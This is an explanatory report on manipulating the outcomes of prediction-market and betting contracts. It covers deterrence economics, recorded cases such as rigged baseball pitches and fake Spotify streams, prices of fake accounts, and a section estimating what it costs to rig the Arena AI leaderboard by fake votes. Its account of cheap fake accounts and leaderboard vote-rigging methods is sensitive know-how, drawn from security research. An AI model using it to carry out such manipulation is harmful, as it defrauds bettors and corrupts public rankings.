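# Cheap AI agents and the deterrents to outcome manipulation

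## What outcome manipulation is and what has held it back

Outcome manipulation means changing the event, measurement or ruling that decides a payout, to profit from the payout. A boxer who bets against himself and loses on purpose is doing it. So is a musician who buys fake plays of his songs on a streaming service that pays him for each play.

AI agents and the growth of prediction markets have given this old practice new importance. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay according to whether a stated event happens. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that trading on the venues registered with the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, passed $25 billion in 2025. Those venues listed roughly 220 contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone. An AI agent is a software system,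 built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents can do some of the work that a manipulator once had to do by hand or pay other people to do.

Most people who could profit by changing a result have not tried. Acting costs money, the market limits what they can win, they may get caught, and they often need accomplices who have their own interests. Each is a deterrent because it lowers the profit a manipulator can expect.

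### Neighbouring practices

Outcome manipulation is influencing an event, or the ruling on its result, to win a bet. Suppose the staff of an office bet on whether the Monday meeting will last past noon. Someone who bets that it will could manipulate the outcome by asking questions until five past twelve. They could also put the wall clock forward ten minutes, if the pool goes by that clock, or pressure the colleague who settles disputes. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, classes the last two methods separately as "resolution manipulation" because the remedies differ. A venue protects an event by keeping out bettors who can influence it, and protects a ruling by separating duties and giving people a right to challenge it. This report uses "outcome manipulation" for both because the bettor makes the same calculation in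 each case.

A secretary who bets that a meeting will finish late because she has seen its nineteen-item agenda is trading on information that others lack, but she isn't changing the outcome. If she owes her employer a duty to keep the agenda confidential, that is insider trading. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about a covert operation to buy event contracts. The law professors Macey and Enriques call it the first American criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. Nobody accuses him of altering the operation to win. Macey and Enriques would leave most informed trading alone, since it makes the market's price a better forecast, and would have regulators focus on contracts whose outcome a bettor can influence.

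Price manipulation needs tickets that people can resell. A colleague conspicuously buys "past noon" tickets, the others conclude that she knows something, and she sells at the higher price before the meeting starts, so it makes no difference to her when the meeting ends. Other traders tend to correct the distorted price, because anyone with a better idea of the true odds can profit by trading against it. The economist Robin Hanson made that argument in "Foul Play in Information Markets", his chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). He knew of only one apparently successful attempt to manipulate prices in such a market, and of many reported failures. This correction doesn't work against the man with the questions, because once he has decided to keep the meeting going, a high price for "past noon" is the right price and a trader who bets against it loses.

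Price manipulation and outcome manipulation overlap when a contract's payout depends on a price. If a contract pays out when bitcoin trades above some level at noon, a trader who buys heavily at 11:59 to push bitcoin past that level manipulates the price in the bitcoin market and the outcome in the prediction market. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that this damages both markets.

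Economists usually sort market manipulation by the means employed, following Allen and Gale (1992), whose article on stock prices distinguished three kinds:

- Action-based manipulation changes the actual or perceived value of an asset by doing something in the world. A trader who bets against a company's shares and then burns down its warehouse belongs here.
- Information-based manipulation works through false statements and rumours. Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager, did this eleven times through posts on Yahoo Finance message boards and made $800,000, as Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, recount.
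- Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. It looks as if it should fail, since a large purchase pushes the price up against the buyer and the later sale pushes it back down. Allen and Gale showed that it can pay all the same, because other traders cannot tell whether a large buyer knows something or is bluffing.

*Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation* (2013) describes trade-based manipulation as the easiest kind to carry out and therefore the more common. Outcome manipulation is nearly always action-based, a kind that Macey and Enriques call "virtually unheard of" in stock markets. They argue that this is because a single trader can almost never do enough damage to change the value of a large public company. Prediction markets lack this protection because many of their contracts concern things that one person can alter in an afternoon.

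### How an event contract pays

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Hahn and Tetlock open their volume with a contract on the 2004 US presidential election from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange that academics at the University of Iowa set up for teaching. On 16 October 2004, traders could pay 39 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if John Kerry won. The buyer would gain 61 cents or lose 39, a fair bet if Kerry had a 39% chance of winning, so people read the price as a probability. Kerry lost, so the contract paid nothing.

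A contract's price only approximates its chance of winning. Macey and Enriques cite an analysis of more than 300,000 contracts on the US exchange Kalshi, in which cheap contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied. An honest buyer of long shots therefore tends to lose money, but low prices attract a manipulator. Two thousand dollars buys 20,000 contracts at 10 cents but only 5,000 at 40 cents, so a 50-point rise in the chance of winning is worth $10,000 in the first case and $2,500 in the second.

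### The profit condition

Whether manipulation is worth attempting comes down to a short sum:

**expected profit = N × q − stake − C − d × F**

N is the number of $1 contracts the manipulator holds, and q is the chance that they pay *after* the manipulation. The stake is what the contracts cost. C is the cost of acting, including equipment, bribes, wages and the manipulator's own time. The last term, the expected penalty, is the chance of getting caught and punished (d) times the punishment's size in money (F).

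A trader might buy 20,000 contracts on an event at 10 cents each. Without interference, the event has a 10% chance of happening, so the contracts are worth exactly what the trader paid. Interfering raises the chance to 60%, but it costs $5,000 and carries a 5% chance of a punishment equivalent to a $100,000 loss.

| | Acting costs $5,000 | Acting costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout (20,000 × 0.60) | $12,000 | $12,000 |
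| Stake | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Cost of acting | −$5,000 | −$500 |
| Expected penalty (0.05 × $100,000) | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| **Expected profit** | **$0** | **$4,500** |

The scheme breaks even if it costs $5,000 and has an expected profit of $4,500 if it costs $500. The market, the police and the law are the same in both columns. But if the chance of getting caught doubles to 10%, even the cheaper scheme has an expected loss of $500.

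Nechepurenko gives a similar condition, in which the gain is the size of the position multiplied by the rise in probability (20,000 × 0.50, or $10,000, in the example). The condition then subtracts the direct cost, the expected cost of detection and sanction, and price impact, which is the amount by which the trader's own buying raises the price. The simpler calculation includes price impact in the stake, so if the buying raises the average price to 15 cents, the same contracts cost $3,000.

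Nechepurenko also proves that if costs stay fixed as the position grows, manipulation is profitable for every position above some threshold and for none below it. In the example, the threshold is 20,000 contracts when acting costs $5,000, and 11,000 when it costs $500. Cheaper action therefore makes manipulation profitable in smaller markets, as well as more profitable in large ones. Nechepurenko points out that fixed costs are a strong assumption. The assumption fails if a bigger position attracts more attention, or if the market price already reflects the risk that someone will interfere.

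The idea of an expected penalty comes from the economics of crime. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham reasoned about punishment in a similar way in the eighteenth century, but the modern version comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. Raising either the probability of conviction or the severity of the punishment makes the offence less attractive.

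Whether the probability and severity of punishment matter equally depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If he cares only about the average result, a 10% rise in the probability deters him as much as a 10% rise in the severity. Severity matters more if he dislikes risk, and probability matters more if he likes it. Judges have long held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and Becker observed that if they are right, offenders must on the whole like risk.

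This matters in the example because the possible results vary widely, even though they average zero. If the bet and the police investigation are independent, the manipulator has a 57% chance of finishing $13,000 ahead, a 38% chance of finishing $7,000 down, and a 5% chance of losing at least $87,000. A cautious person would want an average gain well above zero before trying it. Becker's model also allows for a person's willingness to break the law at all, which the dollar calculation omits and which is probably the deciding factor for many people.

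### Why sabotage for trading profit is rare

In 2003 the press reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a market on political events in the Middle East. Critics said that terrorists could bet on attacks and then commit them, and the plan was cancelled. Hanson's 2006 chapter addressed this fear. He had helped design the market, so he was defending his own work, but he conceded that the idea was not crazy. Airline shares fell on 11 September 2001, and Israeli share and currency prices respond to suicide bombings, so an attacker with the right position could in principle make money.

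He could not find anyone who had. A thorough investigation of trading before the September 11 attacks turned up nothing suspicious. In 1982, when someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, people suspected a bet against the manufacturer's shares, but no one connected a trade to the crime. But some people had bought life insurance on someone and then murdered that person to collect it, and some criminals had shown a company what damage they could do and then demanded payment to stop.

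Hanson based his explanation on that contrast. Someone who murders for life insurance has the financial stake and also commits the act. Most sabotage for trading profit would need two parties, one with money to bet and one with the skill and access to do harm, and they have great difficulty finding each other because both must keep the plan secret. Prices also move for many other reasons, so a backer who wants to be reasonably sure of a profit needs many acts of sabotage. A person well placed to commit one is seldom well placed to commit a series, so the backer must recruit many saboteurs, any of whom may expose him.

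In the base example, making more attempts reduces the risk of losing money but raises the risk of getting caught. Ignoring penalties, a single $5,000 attempt loses money four times in ten, while ten independent attempts of the same kind lose money overall only about one time in twenty. But if each attempt carries its own 5% chance of getting caught, the chance of getting caught at least once in ten attempts is 40%.

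Hanson also pointed out that little money changed hands in prediction markets in 2006, so even a successful saboteur could not win much. Financial markets held far more, but their prices mostly followed large aggregates that no individual could reliably shift. Criminals could also turn to extortion, which carried a greater risk of detection but needed less capital. Hanson made an exception for markets on small matters, such as whether a company project will meet its deadline, because many employees could cause the delay they had bet on. For those markets, he suggested limits on what each employee could bet.

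The closest thing to a real case he found was that of Roger Duronio, a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber. Duronio had expected a bonus of $50,000 and received $32,500. He wrote a logic bomb, hidden code that does its damage at a set time, and planted it on about 1,000 of the firm's computers. On 22 February 2002 he resigned and went straight to his broker to bet against UBS. According to the indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002), he bought 318 put options for about $21,762. These contracts, which gain value when a share price falls, were due to expire on 15 March. The code began deleting files at 9:30 a.m. on 4 March. Assessing and repairing the damage cost the firm more than $3 million.

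The attack did not move the share price of UBS, the Swiss parent bank. Duronio lost his whole stake, which trial testimony put at $23,000, and a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006). Investigators had traced the code to his home computer. One of his brokers testified that he had talked about getting even, and another that he had insisted on betting $20,000 on a collapse within days.

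Two of the usual deterrents were missing here. Duronio already had the skill and the access, so acting took little beyond his time, and he needed no accomplice. The scheme failed on the other terms of the sum. Three million dollars of damage was far too little to move the shares of a global bank, so q hardly rose, and an angry former administrator with a large, urgent bet against his old employer was very easy to identify as a suspect.

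In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson added the case of a man who bet against a European company's shares and poisoned its chief executive in 2010. The victim survived and the police caught the poisoner. The closest thing to successful sabotage that Hanson found was ransomware and data theft by people who had first sold the target's shares. He concluded that success seems confined to individuals who trade with their own money, do the harm personally and feel fairly safe from detection. He expects less sabotage in prediction markets because they usually have much less at stake than stock markets, except when an event is far easier to influence than the value of a firm.

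The evidence that sabotage is rare has a gap, because a saboteur whose fire passes for an accident never appears in court records. Aggarwal and Wu acknowledge the same gap in their study of 142 US stock manipulation cases from 1990 to 2001, all taken from Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement actions. Hanson's failure to find successful cases is good evidence that large, obvious sabotage is uncommon, but much weaker evidence about small schemes that nobody would think to investigate.

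Aggarwal and Wu's cases also give some reason to doubt that thin markets are safe. Most of them took place in small, illiquid markets with light disclosure rules, where there is little money to win but prices are easy to move. These were mainly schemes to push up share prices, so they do not refute Hanson on sabotage. They do suggest that low winnings deter people only while acting is expensive by comparison. This is consistent with the base example, where the threshold drops from 20,000 contracts to 11,000 when acting becomes cheap.

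Much of Hanson's explanation concerns labour. Skilled people are scarce and hard to approach in secret, they can rarely repeat the act, and they may tell others about it. Which of these obstacles remain when software does the work?

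## Recorded cases of bettors changing the outcome

When Hanson looked for saboteurs in 2006, prediction markets held too little money to be worth rigging. In June 2026, people wagered $25 billion on Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, up from less than $5 billion in June 2025, according to The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026). Legal sports betting has also spread to 39 American states since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018. If low winnings helped keep people honest, cases of manipulation should have started to appear, and several have. Of those described here, only the sports cases have led to convictions. In most of the others, the link between the act and a bet is an allegation or a suspicion.

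### Pitches thrown to order

Emmanuel Clase was one of baseball's leading relief pitchers, with a five-year, $20 million contract with the Cleveland Guardians. American sportsbooks let customers bet on the speed of a single pitch, or on whether it would count as a "ball", meaning that it missed the strike zone and the batter did not swing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), Clase began agreeing on pitches in advance with a group of bettors in May 2023. Throwing a ball on purpose needed no equipment and did his team little harm, since a batter walks to first base only after four of them.

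The bettors won about $27,000 on one pitch that May, and $38,000 and $58,000 on two more in June. At first they seem to have had almost no costs, because prosecutors say Clase began asking for payment only in April 2025. News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026) reported that prosecutors at trial put the gamblers' total winnings from inside information on pitches by Clase and his teammate Luis Ortiz at $460,000 or more.

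Even a pitcher can't guarantee the result of his own pitch. One bettor placed a series of combination bets that depended on eight of Clase's pitches missing the strike zone and counting as balls. Seven did, but on the eighth, in May 2025, the batter swung at a bad pitch, which made it a strike, and two bettors lost about $4,000. In the profit condition, q was roughly seven in eight, even though Clase had complete control over the throw.

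According to the indictment, two bettors staked about $13,000 on a pitch by Ortiz on 15 June 2025 and received about $26,000. Prosecutors say they had agreed to pay Ortiz $5,000 for the pitch and Clase $5,000 for arranging it, which left a profit of about $3,000. If the bettors had a 5% chance of getting caught, any punishment worse than a $60,000 loss would have made the scheme unprofitable on average. For Ortiz's next allegedly rigged pitch, twelve days later, the promised bribes rose to $14,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025).

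According to Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026), a firm that monitors betting for signs of corruption flagged Ortiz's two pitches. The indictment later traced suspicious pitches by Clase back to 2023 and relied heavily on his text messages. In one, he told a bettor to send money to the Dominican Republic "as if it were someone else".

On 7 December 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Clase on all four counts, including conspiracy to influence sporting contests by bribery. His lawyers had argued that he took part unknowingly. He faces up to 20 years in prison on each of the most serious counts. The jury convicted Ortiz of conspiracy to launder money but acquitted him of the other three charges, so the government's account of his two pitches remains an allegation. Major League Baseball and its betting partners have capped bets on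 single pitches at $200.

In a similar case in basketball, former NBA player Jontay Porter pleaded guilty in 2024 to leaving games early so that his co-conspirators could win bets on his performance. He too could change the result by doing slightly less work.

### Half a million fake streams

On Monday 29 June 2026, "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd jumped from fourth to first on Spotify's daily US chart. The song had been near the top for weeks, but its streams had just risen by nearly 70% in a day. With one day left in the month, Kalshi was running a market on which artists would have a US number one in June. About $3 million had been traded in the market, and a week earlier traders had given Todd only a 2.5% chance, according to The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026).

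Caleb Davies, a trader who had made more than $1 million on prediction markets and followed the music charts closely, publicly called the jump a fraud the next day. He calculated that it had a one in 77 octillion chance of happening at random. That figure probably overstates how unlikely the jump was, because it assumes that daily changes in streams follow a bell curve, and songs sometimes take off overnight. But Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams as artificial, and the song dropped back to fourth. Kalshi had already paid out on the original chart.

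A contract bought at 2.5 cents would have returned 40 times its price. The Next Web estimates a return of about 20 times the stake, which corresponds to an average price of 5 cents and allows for some price impact. At that rate, a trader who could find enough sellers would have turned $5,000 into $100,000.

Nobody has publicly proved that a bettor was behind the streams. Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, reports that Spotify did not confirm a link to betting and that there is no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders. Nobody has suggested that Todd or his team took part. People also buy fake streams for other reasons, such as collecting royalties or getting a song recommended to more listeners.

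The timing still makes a bettor the most likely explanation. A holder of the Kalshi contract needed the song to be number one for one day before the end of June, and it got there with a day to spare. A promoter would have had less reason to spend heavily on a brief spike for a song already in the top five. Castle, which sells protection against bots, points out that such fake activity only has to last until the market settles. Spotify caught the streams within days, but that was too late.

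When Davies took his concerns to Kalshi, its head of enforcement told him that only Spotify could confirm whether bots had been used. He also suggested that Kalshi's traders might have been copying traders on Polymarket. Davies replied that Polymarket had not offered Todd as an option in its market on that chart. Kalshi later said it was investigating. Spotify asked both companies to remove its logo from their sites, and a Spotify source told The Hollywood Reporter that the company would add checks before publishing its charts.

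### Changing a result from the inside

At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, remarked that people were betting on what he would say. He then spent a few seconds listing the words they had bet on, which changed the outcome and made some of the bettors win. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026) describes the stakes as low. No evidence has emerged that Armstrong had placed a bet himself.

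Prediction market operators caught George Santos, a former member of Congress, betting against his own attendance at the 2026 State of the Union address, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026). The article classes the bet as insider trading, which is right if he had already decided to stay at home. If the bet helped him decide, it was outcome manipulation. An outsider can hardly tell which, because the two cases differ only in why he stayed at home.

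During the 2021 Super Bowl, Yuri Andrade ran onto the field in a pink leotard. He later told a radio station that he had bet $50,000 that a spectator would do this. At the odds he described, he stood to win about $375,000, though the size of the bet is known only from his own account. The police arrested him for trespassing, and the bookmaker reportedly withheld the winnings after he talked publicly about the bet.

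Two other cases concern the settlement source, the record that decides how a contract pays. In one, Polymarket used a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank, to settle bets on when Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. Someone on the think tank's staff allegedly changed the map just before the market settled to show a capture that comprehensive evidence contradicted. People had wagered more than $1.3 million, and the Roosevelt Institute says some may have made a profit of over 33,000%, or 330 times their stake.

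French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors that a Polymarket contract relied on. One trader made $21,398 from a $119 bet, so the odds implied about a half-percent chance of winning. The win does not prove tampering, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen.

### Threats to a journalist

Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported on 10 March 2026 that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. People had wagered more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about the date of an Iranian strike on Israel. The contract's rules excluded intercepted missiles, so some bettors stood to lose unless Fabian changed his report to say that this one had been intercepted.

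Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) retells Fabian's account of what happened. Strangers first sent him polite emails questioning the report's accuracy. Someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree to a correction. A man who had bet on the market offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Then a sender who called himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000, and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. Haim mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and also offered money. Fabian refused to change the report and published a story about the threats.

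Here the messages link the pressure to the bet, though the $900,000 figure comes only from the sender. Sending them cost almost nothing. The attempt failed because it depended on a person who cared more about his reporting than about the money and did not give in to the threats.

### Which deterrents failed

| Case | Link to a bet | Missing deterrent | Deterrent that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
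| Clase's pitches | Proved | Cost of acting | Risk of being caught, after two years |
| Spotify streams | Suspected | Need for accomplices | None before the payout |
| Super Bowl streaker | His own claim | Need for accomplices | Risk of being caught |
| Coinbase call | None known | Cost of acting | Limited winnings |
| Santos's attendance | Reported | Cost of acting | Risk of being caught |
| Myrnohrad map | Alleged | Cost of acting | None before settlement |
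| French weather sensors | Under investigation | Cost of acting, if someone tampered | Limited winnings |
| Threats to Fabian | Stated in the threats | Cost of acting | Dependence on another person |

In most of these cases, one person directly controlled a small, exactly defined event. Clase controlled a pitch, Armstrong a few words, Santos his own attendance, and the think tank's employee a line on a map. Hanson had made an exception for bets on small matters inside a company. Prediction markets and sportsbooks now let the public bet on matters just as small, some of which take seconds to change.

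The baseball case doesn't contradict Hanson's point that backers and saboteurs struggle to find each other, because here they didn't have to search. A longtime friend of Clase's from the Dominican Republic, who had come to live with him, was one of the gamblers and passed the information on to others. The friendship didn't keep the scheme secret, however, since several of the gamblers testified at the trial.

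Unlike the people in the cases of inside control, whoever faked the Spotify streams needed no position at Spotify and no help from the singer, because anyone can play a song. Castle lists other markets that settle on public counts, including one on which streamer has the most hours watched on Twitch in a month. Polymarket's contract on the company with the best AI model at the end of 2026 will settle on a leaderboard built from users' votes. Millions of people could change such a result, and a venue cannot simply bar them all from betting. The same is true of markets that settle on a traded price, such as Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts.

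### How many cases go undetected

Like Hanson's search for saboteurs, this list leaves out people who went undetected, and most of the people on it were easy to notice. Andrade ran across a football field on television and then talked about his bet on the radio. Armstrong made his remarks on a public call. The people who threatened Fabian were threatening a reporter, who could publicize the threats. The fake streams caused a jump so large that a stranger spotted it in the published numbers.

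Subtler versions of the same schemes would be much harder to detect. Bo Naylor, the catcher for seven of Clase's 18 suspect pitches, testified that he had noticed nothing unusual about them and that most fitted the scouting report. A bettor with fake streams could choose a song already close to number one and add just enough to put it on top. If the fake streams were spread over many accounts, the song's total might look normal for a good day.

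In the baseball case, prosecutors identified 20 suspect pitches over about two years, and the monitoring firm first flagged two of them, or one in ten. This is a rough guide to the odds of detection, and it is probably too high for other schemes, because if the firm had flagged none, there would have been no trial and no list of pitches to count. But one flag was enough to expose the whole scheme, because the phones held a record of the earlier pitches.

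Public suspicion also produces false alarms. In 2026, social media users accused the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, of ending a briefing just in time to settle a bet on its length, but later investigations largely debunked the claim. That August, a 21-year-old published made-up election polls under a fake company's name, and many people assumed he was trying to profit on prediction markets. Kalshi examined his account and found no bets on the races in the polls, according to two people who knew about his trades, and he does not appear to have had a Polymarket account.

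Recorded outcome manipulation is therefore still rare, with a handful of cases among thousands of contracts and billions of dollars in bets. But the claim that hardly anyone tries it is weaker than it was in 2006, because since 2023 people have repeatedly changed small results in sport for money, and others are credibly suspected of doing so on prediction markets. The Fader also describes documented fraud as uncommon, but it suggests that a better-executed version of the Spotify scheme may already have succeeded unnoticed, and the public evidence does not rule that out.

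Nobody has reported an AI agent taking part in any of these cases. Clase threw his own pitches, Andrade ran onto the field himself, and the person suspected in the map case is a member of staff. Software carried out the manipulation only in the Spotify case, and Spotify's definition of artificial streams refers to bots or scripts, which can be simple programs that play a song repeatedly. An AI agent could not have replaced Clase or Andrade, but it could do much of the work in a scheme like the one on Spotify, because it could open accounts, play songs and send emails. How much money that would save is unclear from the case, because nobody has published what the half million streams cost.

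## What a fake account, vote or stream costs

Most of the things needed for a scheme like the Spotify one have a market price. Castle lists automation, accounts, phone verification, devices, solutions to puzzles meant to stop bots, and proxies, which are servers that make traffic seem to come from many places. A manipulator pays for some of these once and for others with every fake play.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, wrote this down as a formula when they estimated the cost of rigging a ranking of AI models. With a general set-up cost in place of their particular one, it splits C, the cost of acting, into three parts:

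**C = S + (A ÷ m) × a + A × p**

S is the set-up cost, and A is the number of actions, such as votes or plays. Each account can perform only m actions before the platform blocks it, so the manipulator needs A ÷ m accounts (rounded up), each of which costs a. The cost of a single action is p, which includes network traffic and solving any puzzles. Labour can add to S, as when a programmer writes the bot, or to p, as when someone types out fake comments.

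Suppose set-up costs $1,000, an account costs 50 cents and lasts for 20 votes, and each vote costs a cent. Ten thousand votes then cost $1,350 and a hundred thousand cost $4,500, so ten times the votes cost a little over three times as much. A second campaign can be even cheaper. Castle expects manipulators to keep pools of old, normal-looking accounts and reuse them for one bet after another. If the platform had blocked none of the accounts, another 10,000 votes would cost $100.

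### The price of an account

Most platforms check a new user by sending a code to a phone number. Vendors with farms of thousands of SIM cards get around this by renting out a number for long enough to receive one code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek of the University of Cambridge, introduced an index of the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

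The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, or COTSI, takes its prices from vendors' listings. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. From the top ten, they chose those that published their prices and stock and sold codes of comparable quality. The average gives more weight to prices at which more codes are available, so a low price on only a few codes hardly affects it.

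The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A vendor could avoid physical cards by using virtual numbers, which businesses buy by the thousand, but these often carry data identifying them as virtual, and many platforms block them. The researchers verified fake American Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one big provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from whether the provider used virtual or physical SIMs.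 If a buyer has to pay for failed attempts too, an 8-cent code costs 38 cents per verified account at the first provider and 9 cents at the second.

Prices also differ between platforms. Across all countries, a verification averaged 10 cents for X and Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Jerusalem Post reported a wider gap for American numbers, from 8 cents for X to about $3 for WhatsApp. Roozenbeek suggested that messaging apps may vet new users more strictly, and described X as "quite lax". WhatsApp says it also screens users on technical and behavioural signals, so the code is only part of the cost of a working account there.

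One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Dek explains that vendors recover its cost by selling verification codes for popular apps such as Facebook, and make their profit on all the others. Being obscure therefore does little to protect a platform. If a prediction market starts settling bets on that platform's metrics, vendors probably already stock the phone numbers needed to open fake accounts there.

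The researchers also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so someone who wants to pass for a local needs a local number. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

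The increases are evidence that people buy these accounts for political campaigns, although the researchers infer the buyers' purpose from the timing. The increases are small for a manipulator. At the global average price, 10,000 WhatsApp verifications would cost $11,730 instead of $10,200. Even when an election brings in other buyers, sellers can evidently supply more accounts without charging much more.

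### Views, likes and streams

People who don't want to run fake accounts can buy the activity instead. COTSI quotes a 2022 study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A view cost about a hundredth of a cent and a comment five cents, or 450 times as much. Part of that difference is probably labour, since a comment has to make some sense under its post.

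If a play cost as much as a view, half a million plays would cost about €56. Spotify streams surely cost more, because they had to appear to come from American listeners. For a rough estimate, suppose that 10,000 fake accounts each played the song 50 times. Verifying those accounts at the average American price would cost $2,600, before proxies and labour. Even if the real cost were several times higher, it would be small beside the $95,000 profit that a $5,000 bet on Todd might have made.

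Platforms later remove many of the actions that these prices cover. According to Castle, Reddit said in July 2026 that it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. If only one fake vote in ten remains when a market settles, the bettor pays ten times the listed price for each vote that counts.

### What it would take to rig a leaderboard

The best-studied target is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Polymarket will settle its contract on the best AI model of 2026 using Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December.

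Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. The gap between two scores corresponds to how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, a model 10 points ahead of another should win 51.4% of their contests. In a thousand votes, that is a lead of 514 to 486, which 28 forged votes for the trailing model could erase.

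Huang and colleagues rebuilt the leaderboard offline from about 1.7 million real votes and added simulated fake ones. Their attacker had to guess which model had written each answer, was right 95% of the time, and voted only when the model it wanted to promote seemed to be one of the two being compared. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, compared with 1,668 for the third-placed model and 3,127 for the fifth.

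Those 696 votes required about 45,000 comparisons, because the site has so many models that any given one seldom appears. If nothing limits what one account can do, the number of comparisons hardly matters. Huang and colleagues estimate the total cost in that case at about $440, nearly all of it for sample answers from the ranked models, which the attacker needs to tell the models apart.

The following table uses their formula to show how much different defences would add to the cost, assuming a limit of 50 comparisons per account. The account prices are those of an average American verification (26 cents) and an American WhatsApp number ($3).

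| Defences | Accounts | Cost of 45,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| Limit per account, 26-cent accounts | 900 | $674 |
| Limit per account, $3 accounts | 900 | $3,140 |
| Limit per account, 26-cent accounts, no request used twice | 900 | about $99,000 |

Every cent the site adds to the cost of a comparison, for instance by requiring a puzzle, adds another $450. The attack in the last row is so expensive because Huang and colleagues assume the attacker must collect new sample answers for each new request, at about $2.20 per request.

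That assumption may be too favourable to the defence. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to tell 25 models apart, which identified the right one about 79% of the time on new requests. Training used 4,000 requests per model. At the highest price that Huang and colleagues used, those 100,000 answers would cost about $256, and the attacker could reuse the program for every comparison. More votes would be misdirected than in the first study, but the cost would be far closer to the figure in the second row than to the one in the fourth.

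Min and colleagues also found that a vote between two other models can help the promoted model, because all the scores depend on one another. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 fake votes, a model rose about ten places when the attacker voted on every pair, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it. Sometimes a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank. But the models in these tests typically started around 92nd place out of 129, and the Polymarket contract depends only on first place.

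The tested defences helped only partly. One discarded votes for whichever model was unlikely to win based on past results, but even at its strictest setting the attacker gained at least six places. Another looked for users whose votes differed from everyone else's. When the attacker cast about a fifth of its votes normally, this test caught it only 20% of the time, and the attacker's gain fell by less than 15%.

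Both teams warned the operators in 2024, before publishing. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and Huang and colleagues worked with its staff on adding logins and a further test for bots. The operators said at the time that they knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. They have since reduced the data they commit to sharing. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, written under the site's former name, promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, provides for releasing a fraction of its data. This could make rigging somewhat harder. In the most realistic simulation by Min and colleagues, an attacker with the full voting record gained five places on average, and one who knew only the published scores gained three.

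Two other rules in the 2026 policy may help an attacker. Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, though it usually waits for more, and a new model with few votes is easier to move up or down the ranking. Arena may also show new and leading models more often than the rest, so an attacker would need fewer comparisons to find one. A contest for first place at the end of the year could well involve a model that is both new and leading.

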